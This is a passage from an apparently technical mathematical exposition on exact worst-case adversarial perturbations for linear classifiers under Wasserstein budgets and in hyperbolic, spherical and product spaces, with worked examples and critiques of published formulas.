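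For a linear classifier, let g_j = −y w_j, so that raising g·z lowers the signed score. The adversary's problem is a linear program:

maximise Σ_ij Π_ij g_j subject to Π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j Π_ij = x_i and Σ_ij Π_ij c_ij ≤ ε

An image with n pixels gives n² unknowns, but only the budget ties the pixels together. Putting a price λ ≥ 0 on transport removes that tie. For any plan within the budget, λ(ε − cost) is at least zero, so adding it cannot lower the total:

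Σ_ij Π_ij g_j ≤ λε + Σ_ij Π_ij (g_j − λc_ij) ≤ λε + Σ_i x_i max_j (g_j − λc_ij)

The second step holds because pixel i can do no better than send everything to the destination with the highest value after transport. The last expression no longer contains the plan, and it is an upper bound for every λ. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest of these bounds equals the maximum itself:

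worst-case g·z = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + Σ_i x_i max_j (g_j − λc_ij) ]

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, derive the same dual, but with the signs for a minimisation problem. The dual is convex and piecewise linear in λ, so it can be solved by searching over one number instead of n².

Take three pixels with x = (0.5, 0.5, 0), g = (0, 1, 3), cost |i − j| and ε = 0.7. Before the attack, g·x is 0.5. The bracket equals:

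- 3 − 0.8λ for λ up to 1.5
- 1.5 + 0.2λ for λ between 1.5 and 2
- 0.5 + 0.7λ beyond 2

Its minimum is 1.8, at λ = 1.5, and a direct calculation gives the same value. Moving brightness from pixel 2 to pixel 3 gains 2 per unit of budget, so the adversary moves all 0.5 of pixel 2's brightness. The next best move is from pixel 1 to pixel 3, which gains 3 but uses 2 units of budget, or 1.5 per unit. The remaining budget of 0.2 is enough to move 0.1 of brightness this way. This gives z = (0.4, 0, 0.6) and g·z = 1.8. As in the greedy ℓ1 solution, the adversary uses a shared budget on the best available move first, and the optimal λ is the gain per unit of budget on the last move.

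The dual can also certify that an input is safe, because every λ, even one far from the optimum, gives an upper bound. For the earlier ten-pixel strip with 0.2 in each of the left five pixels, setting λ = 1 in the bracket gives −0.2, so no image within the budget of 0.6 has a score below 0.2. The adversary can reach 0.2 by moving all the mass in the fourth and fifth pixels to the sixth.

Certificates for networks are harder to obtain. Wong and colleagues point out that many methods pass a range for each pixel from layer to layer. A small moved-mass budget can let any single pixel lose all its mass to its neighbours or fill up from them, so the separate ranges barely constrain the image.

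### Finding the plan as well as the value

The optimal λ gives the worst-case loss, but adversarial training also needs the worst-case image. Moving each pixel's brightness to the destination that maximises g_j − λc_ij may not produce that image, because destinations can tie. In the three-pixel example, at λ = 1.5, leaving pixel 1's brightness in place and moving it to pixel 3 give the same value. The correct plan moves exactly a fifth of it. Moving none gives g·z = 1.5, which is inexact, while moving all of it uses 1.5 units of budget, more than twice the amount allowed.

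Wu and colleagues give a similar example with two pixels. They add that a tiny rounding error can break the tie and push the plan over budget, and that resolving ties through the remaining optimality conditions generally requires solving a linear system.

For this single linear problem, we can avoid the difficulty by mixing a plan within the budget, from a λ slightly too high, with a plan over the budget, from a λ slightly too low. Here the two plans use 0.5 and 1.5 units of budget, so a mixture with weight 0.2 on the second plan uses exactly 0.7. The mixture is always valid, and it falls short of the maximum by at most ε times the gap between the two values of λ.

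Wu and colleagues instead smooth the problem with an entropy term, which favors plans that spread brightness over many destinations. Each pixel i then splits its brightness among destinations j in proportion to exp((g_j − λc_ij)/γ), where γ sets the amount of smoothing. With their γ = 0.001, the example's λ rises to about 1.5007, and pixel 1 correctly sends a fifth of its brightness to pixel 3.

With heavy smoothing (γ = 1) and the same budget, g·z reaches only about 1.60. Some brightness moves from pixel 2 back to pixel 1, against the flow, so the plan's transport cost is 0.7 although the new image is only 0.67 away from the original.

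### Solvers for networks

Wong and colleagues' attack takes a gradient step on the image, then projects the result onto the moved-mass budget, with an entropy term added to the projection problem. Their solver, projected Sinkhorn, repeats three steps. It rescales the rows of the transport plan so that the mass leaving each pixel equals the pixel's original mass, rescales the columns to match the projected image, and adjusts the penalty on moving mass according to whether the plan is over or under budget.

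Wu and colleagues tested how much this smoothing matters. They drew two random images of 400 pixels at distance 0.797 from each other and projected one onto a budget of 0.5 around the other. An exact projection should land at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn landed at 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 as they reduced the smoothing, and it failed numerically when they reduced it further. With a budget of 1, the image was already within the budget and should not have moved, but the solver moved it to a distance of 0.555 or less. An attack that takes small steps is therefore pulled back toward the original image at every projection and stays near it.

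Wu and colleagues offer two replacements, both of which adjust the transport plan and sum its columns to get the image. In dual projection, the attack takes a gradient step on the plan and projects the result exactly. Unlike the linear problem, this projection has a unique best plan for every λ, so bisection on λ converges to the solution. The second method, Frank-Wolfe, solves the lightly smoothed linear problem at each step and moves the current plan part of the way towards that solution. Projected gradient steps with dual projection converge to the true worst case when the score is linear, but for a network they may stop at a local worst case.

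| Attack | Smoothing | MNIST accuracy, budget 0.5 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original settings | heavy | 40.1% | 85.7% |
| Dual projection | none | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | light | 0.1% | 3.7% |

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. Both networks were about 95% accurate or better without an attack. Reducing the smoothing lowered projected Sinkhorn's CIFAR-10 figure to 65.6% before numerical problems set in. Wong and colleagues had needed a budget of 0.1, twenty times larger, to lower a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. Most of the apparent robustness to their attack at small budgets was an artifact of the solver.

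Wong and colleagues also noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, and they attributed this to moving mass. Wu and colleagues attribute it to smoothing. When every pixel spreads its brightness evenly over its neighbours, the flows cancel in flat regions but leave a net change at edges. With little smoothing, the perturbations moved only a few pixels' worth of brightness, and the pattern returned when Wu and colleagues increased the smoothing.

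All these attacks save time by letting brightness move only within a small window around each pixel, usually 5 × 5, because a full transport plan for a 224 × 224 colour image would have billions of entries. The windowed attack is still valid but can be weaker. The dual no longer works as a certificate, because its maximum over j leaves out destinations that the full budget allows.

### Brightness limits and the faults in the first setup

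In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found two faults in the original setup. One was in the definition of the budget. Wong and colleagues measured distance after scaling both images to total brightness 1, so dimming an image adds no distance. When Hu and colleagues divided the brightness of the MNIST test images by 30, a network trained against the original attack misclassified 86% of them, although all were at distance zero from the originals. The original attack never produced such dimmed images, because it scales its output back to the original total.

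A distance that ignores total brightness is not a metric on images, which causes a problem similar to the one with seminorms. Suppose a linear classifier has w·x > 0 for an input with true label +1. Dimming the image uses no budget and lowers the score w·x + b towards b. Only an all-black image would reach b, and the distance is undefined there because such an image cannot be scaled to total brightness 1. Under the logistic loss, there is therefore no worst-case point, even with a budget of zero. Hu and colleagues fix this by requiring the new image to have the same total brightness as the original and every pixel to stay in [0, 1].

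The other fault was that Wong and colleagues' code clipped the image after the projection, while their guarantee that smoothed solutions stay within the budget covers only the projection itself. Clipping would be harmless under an ℓp budget, but under a Wasserstein budget it causes a problem because it lowers the image's total brightness. The distance to the clipped image is then undefined if the definition requires equal totals, as Wu and colleagues' does, and can grow if the totals are rescaled first.

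In one example, a strip of ten pixels has the first, second and tenth at 1 and the rest at 0. Moving the first pixel's brightness onto the second gives an image at distance 0.33 from the original, with the total brightness of each scaled to 1. Clipping then cuts the second pixel from 2 to 1, and after rescaling, the tenth pixel holds half of the brightness instead of a third. The clipped image is at distance 1.67 from the original, five times as far as before clipping.

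Hu and colleagues report that the invalid clipping rarely pushed the original attack over budget, because its inexact solver often used less than half of the budget before clipping. With a stronger attack that reached the edge of the budget, clipping left images over budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

The exact linear adversary also changes when pixels have an upper limit. In the three-pixel example, suppose the original image was (1, 1, 0), which scales to (0.5, 0.5, 0). No scaled pixel may then exceed 0.5, but the earlier solution puts 0.6 in the third. The best allowed image is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), with g·z = 1.7 instead of 1.8. The dual needs a price μ_j ≥ 0 for space in each pixel as well as a price for transport. With r for the limit, it becomes:

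min over λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0 of [ λε + r Σ_j μ_j + Σ_i x_i max_j (g_j − λc_ij − μ_j) ]

The search is now over n + 1 multipliers instead of one. Setting λ = 1, μ₃ = 1 and the other multipliers to zero gives 1.7, which confirms the example.

Hu and colleagues build the limit into the Sinkhorn projection and stop only when the plan is at most 1% over budget. The extra constraint raised the running time on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous one's dual variables reduced it to 38 minutes. They also replaced the original gradient step, which used only the sign of each gradient entry, with a larger step that also uses the entry's size. With a budget of 0.13, a network trained against the original attack had 94% accuracy on MNIST under that attack and 39% under the new one.

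Wu and colleagues enforce the limit only once, at the end of the attack, with a slower projection. Before that correction, one batch of their dual-projection images on MNIST contained a pixel value of 4.1, and up to 15.8% of an image's brightness lay above the limit. The correction makes the images valid to about three decimal places but weakens the attack. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy on MNIST was 42.6% without the correction and 63.4% with it, so part of the attack's apparent strength came from invalid images.

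An image corrected at the end is not necessarily the worst case among possible images. Wu and colleagues ran Frank-Wolfe with the final correction against an MNIST network adversarially trained with projected Sinkhorn. The network's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.5. A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the true worst case can't rise with the budget. The solutions at the larger budgets must therefore have been inexact.

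## The exact worst-case point in hyperbolic and spherical space

In a curved space, the adversary moves the input along a shortest path because it can't simply add a perturbation. For a linear classifier, the worst-case point has a closed form because the adversary only has to choose the right path and follow it for a distance equal to the budget.

### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

Researchers embed hierarchical data, such as a taxonomy of words, in hyperbolic space. An embedding assigns each item a point, ideally so that distances between points match distances between items. Its distortion measures how much these distances differ.

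A binary tree of depth 20 shows why flat space is a poor fit for trees. The tree has about a million leaves, each 20 steps from the root and at least 2 steps from every other leaf. If an embedding in the plane matched these distances exactly, discs of radius 1 around the leaves would not overlap, and they would all fit inside a disc of radius 21. The large disc has only 441 times the area of a small one, so at most 441 leaves fit. In the hyperbolic plane, a disc of radius r has area 2π(cosh r − 1), which grows about as fast as e^r, and the large disc has about 1.2 billion times the area of a small one.

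Chien, Pan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Highly Scalable and Provably Accurate Classification in Poincaré Balls* that two-dimensional hyperbolic space can represent trees with arbitrarily low distortion, which Euclidean space can't do even with unlimited dimensions. When the distortion is low, a budget on hyperbolic distance also limits how far the adversary can move an input within the tree.

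The geometry can also matter for accuracy. In *Large-Margin Classification in Hyperbolic Space*, Cho, DeMeo and colleagues (2018) embedded several real networks in two-dimensional hyperbolic space and predicted which group each node belonged to. One network contained 105 political books, with links between books bought by the same customers. A hyperbolic linear classifier scored 0.73 out of 1 on this network, and an ordinary linear classifier on the same embedding scored 0.66. Ordinary classifiers on Euclidean embeddings reached at most 0.37, even with 25 dimensions. On two networks with only two well-separated groups, the hyperbolic and ordinary classifiers tied on the hyperbolic embedding.

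### The Lorentz model

The Lorentz model represents d-dimensional hyperbolic space with d + 1 coordinates, x = (x0, x1, …, xd). It replaces the dot product with the Minkowski product:

x*z = x0z0 − x1z1 − … − xdzd

The space consists of all points with x*x = 1 and x0 > 0. For d = 2, these points form a bowl whose lowest point is (1, 0, 0). The distance between two points is:

d(x, z) = acosh(x*z)

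Here acosh is the inverse of cosh r = (e^r + e^(−r))/2. The distance from the lowest point to x is acosh(x0), so the coordinates grow exponentially with distance.

Without the condition x0 > 0, there would be a second, upside-down bowl. The product of two points on different bowls is at most −1, so the distance between them is undefined. Weber and colleagues nevertheless allow both bowls in most of their paper.

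A geodesic is a shortest route within the space. Every geodesic that starts at x has the form:

z(r) = cosh(r) x + sinh(r) u, where x*u = 0 and u*u = −1

The vector u is the direction of travel at x, and r is the distance travelled. Multiplying out confirms that z*z = cosh² r − sinh² r = 1 and x*z = cosh r.

Some papers, including *Linear Classifiers in Product Space Forms* (Tabaghi, Pan and colleagues, 2021), define the product with the opposite sign. Mixing the two conventions can flip every label or put a negative number under a square root.

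### Linear classifiers and their boundaries

A linear classifier in the Lorentz model has d + 1 weights w and outputs +1 if w*x > 0 and −1 otherwise. Cho and colleagues require w*w < 0, because otherwise the boundary w*z = 0 misses the bowl and every input gets the same label. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any label, so we can scale w so that w*w = −1. The classifier needs no offset b, because planes through the origin of the larger space produce every hyperplane of the hyperbolic space.

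One can also define the boundary from within the space, as all geodesics that pass through a point p on the boundary and are perpendicular there to a fixed direction. *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026) proves that this definition reduces to a linear condition of the form w*z = 0. Chien and colleagues use the same hyperplanes in the Poincaré ball, which represents the space inside a ball of radius 1 with coordinates x_i/(1 + x0).

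The signed distance from x to the boundary is asinh(w*x), where asinh is the inverse of sinh r = (e^r − e^(−r))/2. Cho and colleagues proved this by mapping the problem to a half-space in which the boundary becomes half of an ordinary sphere. *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2023) uses a shorter argument, based on the mirror image of x in the boundary, x + 2(w*x)w. The distance from x to the boundary is half the distance from x to this image. If s = w*x, the product of x and its image is 1 + 2s², so the distance between them is acosh(1 + 2s²), and half of that is asinh|s|.

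Several published versions of these formulas contain misprints that matter to anyone who codes them:

- The main text of Weber and colleagues gives the distance to the boundary with sinh instead of asinh, although their definition of the margin and their appendix have asinh. For an input with w*x = 5, the distance is 2.3, but the misprinted formula gives 74.
- *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* prints the reflection with the wrong sign for its own convention, which puts the image outside the space.
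- *Even Faster Hyperbolic Random Forests* (2025) gives the distance for a general curvature with an extra minus sign. As printed, the distance from a point to itself is acosh(−1), which is undefined. Tabaghi and colleagues have the correct version.

### Deriving the worst-case point

Take an input x with true label +1 and scale w so that w*w = −1. Let s = w*x = sinh d, so that d is the signed distance to the boundary. Now split w into a multiple of x and a remainder t:

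w = s x + t, where t = w − s x

Since x*t = 0, the remainder is a direction in which the adversary can leave x. Also t*t = −1 − s², so t has length √(1 + s²) = cosh d. After a distance r in direction u, the score is:

w*z(r) = s cosh r + (t*u) sinh r

The adversary chooses u and r. For directions at x, the Minkowski product is minus an ordinary inner product. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, t*u is therefore at least −cosh d, and it reaches this value only when u points along t. The lowest score at distance r is:

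sinh d cosh r − cosh d sinh r = sinh(d − r)

This falls as r grows, so the adversary uses the whole budget α. Written for any scaling of w with w*w < 0, the result is:

worst-case point = cosh(α) x + sinh(α) (w − (w*x)x) / √((w*x)² − w*w)

signed distance at that point = d − α

For an input with true label −1, the adversary uses −w instead of w. The square root is positive when w*w < 0, so the formula never divides by zero and a worst-case point always exists. This point is unique if the loss strictly falls as the score rises. For a correctly classified positive input, the label changes only if α reaches d. At α = d the score is zero, which this classifier labels −1.

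The triangle inequality gives the same limit without coordinates. In any metric space, moving an input by α can bring it at most α closer to the boundary. In hyperbolic space the adversary can always reach this limit, because the geodesic that meets the boundary at a right angle continues indefinitely on the other side, and each unit of movement along it brings the input one unit closer to the boundary or, after crossing, one unit farther past it.

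In the normalised logistic regression of Weber and colleagues, the loss depends only on the signed distance d, so the robust loss for a positive input is log(1 + e^(α − d)). This matches the Euclidean case, where the adversary also subtracts a constant from the signed distance. But the amount by which the score w*x falls depends on the input. With α = 0.7, an input with score 0.59 drops to −0.14, while an input with score 10 drops to 4.9.

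If every training point lies on the correct side of the boundary with margin γ, then every perturbed point has a signed distance of at least γ − α from the boundary, counting the correct side as positive. The classifier with the largest margin therefore also has the largest worst-case margin for any budget. Weber and colleagues instead give a lower bound of γ/cosh(α) for the margin after perturbation. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, their bound is 0.89, but a point at distance 1 that moves 0.5 straight towards the boundary ends up at distance 0.5.

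Parts of the exact solution have appeared in other forms. Tabaghi and colleagues give a formula for the nearest boundary point, which is the worst-case point for α = d. Weber and colleagues solve the inner maximisation by guessing the coordinate z0 and calculating the rest.

The most similar method is the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes, 2024). It takes one step along the geodesic in the direction of the loss gradient, scaled to use the whole budget. For a binary linear classifier whose loss strictly decreases as the score increases, the gradient points along t, so this step lands exactly on the worst-case point.

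With several classes, one step does not always reach the exact worst-case point. Van Spengler and colleagues tested the geodesic attack on four classes in the hyperbolic plane, using a model that scored each class by the signed distance to its own hyperplane. They compared it with a straight-line attack of the same hyperbolic length. The geodesic attack was stronger when the aim was only to lower the predicted class's score, but the straight-line attack was stronger when the aim was to raise the cross-entropy loss, which depends on all four scores. They caution that these results are highly sensitive to the dataset and the model parameters.

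### A worked example in the hyperbolic plane

The input x = (1.543, 1.175, 0) has true label +1 and lies at distance 1 from the lowest point of the bowl. The weights are w = (0, −0.5, −0.866), so w*w = −1. The score is w*x = 0.588, and the signed distance is d = asinh(0.588) = 0.558.

| Budget α | Worst-case point | Signed distance there | Label there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.333, 0.790, −0.389) | 0.058 | +1 |
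| 0.558 | (1.330, 0.760, −0.439) | 0 | −1 |
| 0.7 | (1.344, 0.696, −0.566) | −0.142 | −1 |

With a budget of 0.5, no allowed point changes the label, but with 0.7 the adversary can cross the boundary. Up to rounding, the last point satisfies z*z = 1 and acosh(x*z) = 0.7, so it lies in the space and uses the whole budget.

Because w0 = 0 here, an ordinary linear classifier on the last two coordinates would give the same labels. The Euclidean distance from (1.175, 0) to its boundary is 0.588, slightly more than the hyperbolic distance. An adversary with a hyperbolic budget of 0.57 can therefore change the label, even though the Euclidean formula implies that the input is safe. The gap between the two distances grows farther from the boundary. A Euclidean distance of 10 corresponds to a hyperbolic distance of only 3.0.

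A straight step of 0.7 in the correct direction u, instead of a step along the geodesic, gives the point z = x + 0.7u. This point is invalid because z*z is 0.51 instead of 1. But x*z is 1, so the distance formula returns zero, and a check of the distance alone would accept the point. Rescaling z so that z*z = 1 puts it back on the bowl, but at distance 0.87, which exceeds the budget of 0.7. For budgets of 1 or more, this rescaling is impossible.

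The check z*z = 1 can also fail far from the lowest point. At distance 20, x0 is about 240 million and its square is about 5.9 × 10¹⁶. Double-precision arithmetic stores numbers of that size in steps of 8, so the computed x*x can't reliably equal 1.

### Weights without a boundary

If training produces weights with w*w ≥ 0, no point changes the label, but the inner maximisation still has a solution. Suppose w*w = 1 and w0 > 0. Then w is a point of the space, and the score w*z is the cosh of the distance from w to z, so every input gets the label +1. For an input with true label +1, the loss is highest at the allowed point closest to w.

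The geodesic formula finds this point as long as the budget doesn't exceed the distance from x to w. With a larger budget, it returns a point past w, which is not the worst case. For example, take w = (1, 0, 0) and the same input x, at distance 1 from w. With a budget of 1.5, the formula returns a point with score 1.13, but the worst-case point is w itself, with score 1. If x = w, the formula gives 0/0, although x is already the worst-case point.

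When w*w = 0 and w0 > 0, the lowest score within the budget is e^(−α) times the original score, so it approaches zero as α grows but never reaches it. These weights can still define a useful classifier if the threshold is a positive number c instead of zero. The boundary w*z = c is a horosphere, which is the limit of a sphere as its centre moves to infinity.

*Horospherical Decision Boundaries for Large Margin Classification in Hyperbolic Space* (2023) gives a closed form for the distance from a point to a horosphere, measured along the geodesic to the horosphere's centre at infinity. In Lorentz coordinates, the signed distance is ln(w*x/c). When w*w = 0, the worst-case perturbation moves the input along the same geodesic, and for a positive input it lowers the signed distance by exactly α.

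### The spherical counterpart

Tabaghi and colleagues mention cycles in graphs and similarities between texts as structures that suit a sphere. Points on the unit sphere satisfy x·x = 1 with the ordinary dot product, and the distance between two points x and z is the angle between them, acos(x·z). A linear classifier with w·w = 1 outputs the sign of w·x. Its boundary is a great circle or, in higher dimensions, a great sphere. The signed distance from x to the boundary is d = asin(w·x).

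The derivation is the same as before, with cos and sin in place of cosh and sinh. The remainder t = w − (w·x)x has length cos d, and for true label +1 the adversary moves directly away from w:

z = cos(α) x − sin(α) (w − (w·x)x) / √(1 − (w·x)²)

The score falls from sin d to sin(d − α), but unlike in hyperbolic space, it can't keep falling indefinitely. At α = d + π/2 the adversary reaches −w, the point opposite w, where the score is −1. With a larger budget, the worst-case point stays at −w.

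On a globe with w at the north pole, the score is the sine of the latitude. An input at 30° north with true label +1 gives:

| Budget | Point from the formula | Score there | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 10° north | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 50° | 20° south | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 120° | south pole | −1 | −1 |
| 150° | 60° south, beyond the pole | −0.87 | −1 |

In the last row, the formula without a cap gives a point past the pole, on the way back up the other side. This output is valid but inexact. Replacing α with the smaller of α and d + π/2 corrects it.

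The formula also gives 0/0 when x = w or x = −w. At x = w, every direction leads away from w equally fast, so for budgets α below 180° all points at distance α tie for the worst case. At x = −w, an input with true label +1 is already at its worst-case point.

### Products of spaces

Data with both cycles and branches can be represented in a product space, which gives each input a Euclidean part, a spherical part and a hyperbolic part. Tabaghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which embedding the Facebook network in a product space produced over 30% less distortion than using Euclidean or hyperbolic space alone. In their own tests on single-cell gene-expression data, low-dimensional product spaces improved classification by about 15% on average over Euclidean spaces of the same dimension.

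Their classifier adds up the signed distances d_E, d_S and d_H from each part to its own boundary, with positive weights a_E, a_S and a_H:

score = a_E d_E + a_S d_S + a_H d_H + b

They measure the distance between two inputs as the square root of the sum of (a_i r_i)², where r_i is the distance between the inputs' i-th parts. They say that the score is not the distance to the overall boundary and is unrelated to it. But if the curved parts have curvature 1 and −1, as in the formulas above, the two are proportional over a wide range.

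To see this, suppose the adversary moves part i by r_i along its worst-case geodesic. For a positive input, this lowers d_i by r_i and the score by a_i r_i. The adversary therefore wants the largest sum of the a_i r_i when the sum of their squares is at most α². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best choice is to make all the a_i r_i equal. With k parts, each equals α/√k, so:

lowest score within the budget = score − √k α

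distance to the boundary = |score| / √k

Both formulas hold until the spherical part reaches the point opposite its weights. After that, the adversary leaves the spherical part there and divides the remaining budget among the other parts, much as the Euclidean adversary does when a feature reaches the edge of the box. If all parts are spherical and b is large enough, no budget changes the label.

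For example, an input could combine the hyperbolic point at signed distance 0.558 with the spherical point at 30° north, whose signed distance is 0.524 radians. With a_S = a_H = 1, b = 0 and no Euclidean part, the score is 1.08. The boundary is 0.765 away, so treating the score as a distance would overstate the safe budget. With a budget of 0.8, the adversary moves each part by 0.566 and lowers the score to −0.05, which changes the label. Using the whole budget on the hyperbolic part is an inexact solution that misses this change, because it leaves the score at 0.28.

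## The published hyperbolic formula and when it has no solution

The geodesic formula gives the hyperbolic worst-case point directly. Theorem 4.1 of Weber et al. (2020) gives a different formula, which starts from a guess of the coordinate z0 and solves for the other coordinates. It gives the exact worst-case point if the guess is right, but otherwise it gives an inexact solution or none. The theorem includes no method for choosing the guess.

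In a 2022 revision, Weber and colleagues left the theorem unchanged but replaced their lower bound on the margin after perturbation, γ/cosh(α), with the exact value, γ − α.

### From the hyperbolic problem to a sphere

Take an input x with true label +1. The adversary wants the lowest score w*z, which is the same as the highest value of −w*z. Two conditions restrict z. It must lie in the space, so z*z = 1, and its distance from x must be at most α, so x*z ≤ cosh α. Written out in coordinates, this is the problem that Weber and colleagues call CERT, short for certification:

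maximise −w0z0 + w1z1 + … + wdzd

subject to −(x1z1 + … + xdzd) ≤ cosh α − x0z0 and z1² + … + zd² = z0² − 1

The rewritten distance condition is valid only on the bowl that contains x. Every point on the other bowl satisfies it, because x*z is negative there. Code that allows both bowls therefore has to check that z0 and x0 have the same sign.

Once z0 is fixed, the last condition puts (z1, …, zd) on a sphere of radius √(z0² − 1). The objective is linear on this sphere, and the distance condition is a single linear inequality. The only remaining unknown is a direction. Write x∖0 for (x1, …, xd), which is x without its first coordinate, and define z∖0 and w∖0 in the same way. Three unit vectors then describe the problem:

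- w̌ = w∖0/‖w∖0‖ is the direction of the weights.
- x̌ = −x∖0/‖x∖0‖ points from the input back towards the origin, the lowest point of the bowl.
- ž = z∖0/√(z0² − 1) is the direction to find.

Dividing the distance condition by ‖x∖0‖√(z0² − 1) gives the reduced problem:

maximise w̌·ž subject to x̌·ž ≤ b and ‖ž‖ = 1

where b = (cosh α − x0z0) / (‖x∖0‖√(z0² − 1))

The inequality keeps ž inside a cap of the unit sphere centred on the input's direction. For example, when b = −0.776, ž can be at most 39° from that direction.

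### The sign of the objective

Because the loss falls as y(w*z) rises, the adversary must minimise y(w*z). Weber and colleagues instead replace the maximum of the loss with the maximum of y(w*z) in equation C.10 of their appendix, and define new weights w′ = −yw to match. Taken literally, this replacement gives the point where the loss is lowest.

In the worked example from the hyperbolic plane, the input has signed distance 0.558 and the budget is 0.7. An adversary who followed C.10 would move the input away from the boundary, to signed distance 1.258. This would lower the logistic loss of the signed distance from 0.45 to 0.25, whereas the worst-case perturbation would raise it to 0.77.

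The weights appear as w, without the prime, in the next equation in the appendix. If w is the original classifier's weight vector, CERT is correct for inputs with label +1 and reversed for inputs with label −1. If w still means −yw, CERT is reversed for both labels. Replacing w with w′ = yw makes CERT correct for both labels.

The mistake is easy to miss because the main text states CERT without the label. None of the four NeurIPS reviews of Weber and colleagues' paper mentions the sign. One reviewer didn't have time to check the whole supplement, and another wrote that the text doesn't make clear why solving the maximisation problem finds the correct adversarial example.

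The code may well have had the right sign, because Weber and colleagues report clear differences between budgets. With the sign reversed, a correctly classified input would move away from the boundary and keep its label. They used only examples that changed the label, so their results would then have depended little on the budget.

### Solving for the direction

The proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes that the best ž lies on the edge of the cap, where x̌·ž = b. It splits the direction of the weights into a part along x̌ and a part at right angles to it:

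w̌ = ξx̌ + ζx̌⊥, with ζ ≥ 0

Here x̌⊥ is a unit vector orthogonal to x̌, and ξ equals w̌·x̌. On the edge of the cap, the objective becomes ξb + ζ(x̌⊥·ž). The first term no longer depends on ž. To make the second as large as possible, the rest of ž has to point along x̌⊥, and because ž has length 1, that rest has length √(1 − b²). Restoring the radius of the sphere gives the published formula:

z = (z0, √(z0² − 1) (b x̌ + √(1 − b²) x̌⊥))

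Geometrically, this is the point on the edge of the cap closest to w̌.

In the worked example, x = (1.543, 1.175, 0), w = (0, −0.5, −0.866) and α = 0.7. The geodesic formula gave the worst-case point (1.344, 0.696, −0.566), so the right guess is z0 = 1.344. The published formula then proceeds as follows:

1. The radius is √(1.344² − 1) = 0.898.
2. The cap has b = (1.255 − 1.543 × 1.344)/(1.175 × 0.898) = −0.776.
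3. The input lies along the first axis, so x̌ = (−1, 0). The weights have a negative second component, so x̌⊥ = (0, −1).
4. The direction is −0.776 × (−1, 0) + 0.631 × (0, −1) = (0.776, −0.631).
5. Multiplying by the radius gives (0.696, −0.566).

The result matches the geodesic solution, with a score of −0.142.

### Which guesses give a valid point

For their experiments, Weber and colleagues state that CERT has solutions when z0 lies between x0 cosh α − Δ and x0 cosh α + Δ, where Δ = √((x0² − 1)(cosh² α − 1)). The range is easier to read in terms of distance from the origin. If x lies at distance r, then x0 = cosh r and Δ = sinh r sinh α, so the range becomes:

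cosh(r − α) < z0 < cosh(r + α)

These are the values for which b lies strictly between −1 and 1. When the budget is smaller than r, they cover all the points the adversary can reach except the nearest to and farthest from the origin. When the budget is larger than r, the adversary can also reach the origin and every point closer to it than α − r, but the range excludes these points. There b is above 1, so the square root in the formula is imaginary, even though every direction is allowed.

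The edge assumption can also fail inside the range. If w̌ itself lies in the cap, the adversary does best by choosing it, and the point on the edge is inexact for that z0. The full solution at a fixed z0 > 1 depends on b as follows:

| Value of b | Allowed directions | Best direction |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | none | none |
| from −1 to w̌·x̌ | a cap without w̌ inside it | b x̌ + √(1 − b²) x̌⊥ |
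| from w̌·x̌ to 1 | a cap that contains w̌ | w̌ |
| above 1 | all | w̌ |

Raising the budget in the worked example to 1.5 produces both of the last two cases, since w̌·x̌ is 0.5. For z0 = 1.13, b is 0.98, and the published formula gives a score of −0.34, while the direction w̌ gives −0.53. For z0 = 1.1, b is 1.22 and the formula has no real value, but w̌ gives a valid point with a score of −0.46.

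These failures don't affect the best point over all z0. When w*w < 0, the worst-case point uses the whole budget, so it lies on the edge of the cap for its own z0. It is also at least α − r from the origin, because any point closer than that is less than α from x. The published formula and range therefore miss no better point in the interior, provided the search finds the best z0. This requires w*w < 0. For weights without a boundary, the worst-case point can lie inside the budget, and the formula misses it because it assumes the point is on the edge.

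### Inputs for which the formula is undefined

At the origin, x∖0 is zero, so x̌ is 0/0 and b has a zero in its denominator. The stated range also shrinks to nothing, because both ends equal cosh α. The worst-case point is still easy to find. The distance from the origin to z depends only on z0, so every direction is equally far, and the adversary moves by α in the direction of w̌:

z = (cosh α, sinh α w̌)

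An input at the origin is plausible. In their analysis of embedded trees, Weber and colleagues assume that the root is at the origin.

When w∖0 is parallel to x∖0, the component of w̌ orthogonal to x̌ is zero, so code that normalizes it to get x̌⊥ divides by zero. The proof works with any unit vector orthogonal to x̌, and all of them give the same score at a fixed z0. The choice doesn't matter at the worst-case point either, because b is −1 or 1 there and √(1 − b²) is zero.

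In this parallel case, however, the best z0 is at one end of the range, and the range that Weber and colleagues print excludes its ends. With w = (0, −1, 0) and a budget of 0.7, the worst-case point for the example input is (1.045, 0.305, 0), where z0 is at the lower end, cosh(0.3). A search inside the range can get arbitrarily close to this point. If the search includes the end, rounding may push b slightly below −1 and make the square root imaginary. Setting b to −1 when this happens fixes the problem.

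Finally, z0 = 1 makes the radius zero and b undefined. The only point with this z0 is the origin, which is valid whenever α ≥ r.

### Searching over z0

Weber and colleagues describe a binary search for z0 in which they solve CERT and check whether the result is an adversarial example. A binary search must determine which half of the interval contains the answer, but checking the label doesn't reveal that here.

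In the worked example with budget 0.7, the range is 1.045 to 2.828. The table includes both endpoints and a guess on either side of them.

| Guess of z0 | b | Lowest score at this z0 | Label there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | −1.35 | no allowed point | – |
| 1.045 | −1 | 0.152 | +1 |
| 1.344 | −0.776 | −0.142 | −1 |
| 1.491 | −0.804 | −0.124 | −1 |
| 1.937 | −0.889 | 0.081 | +1 |
| 2.828 | −1 | 1.323 | +1 |
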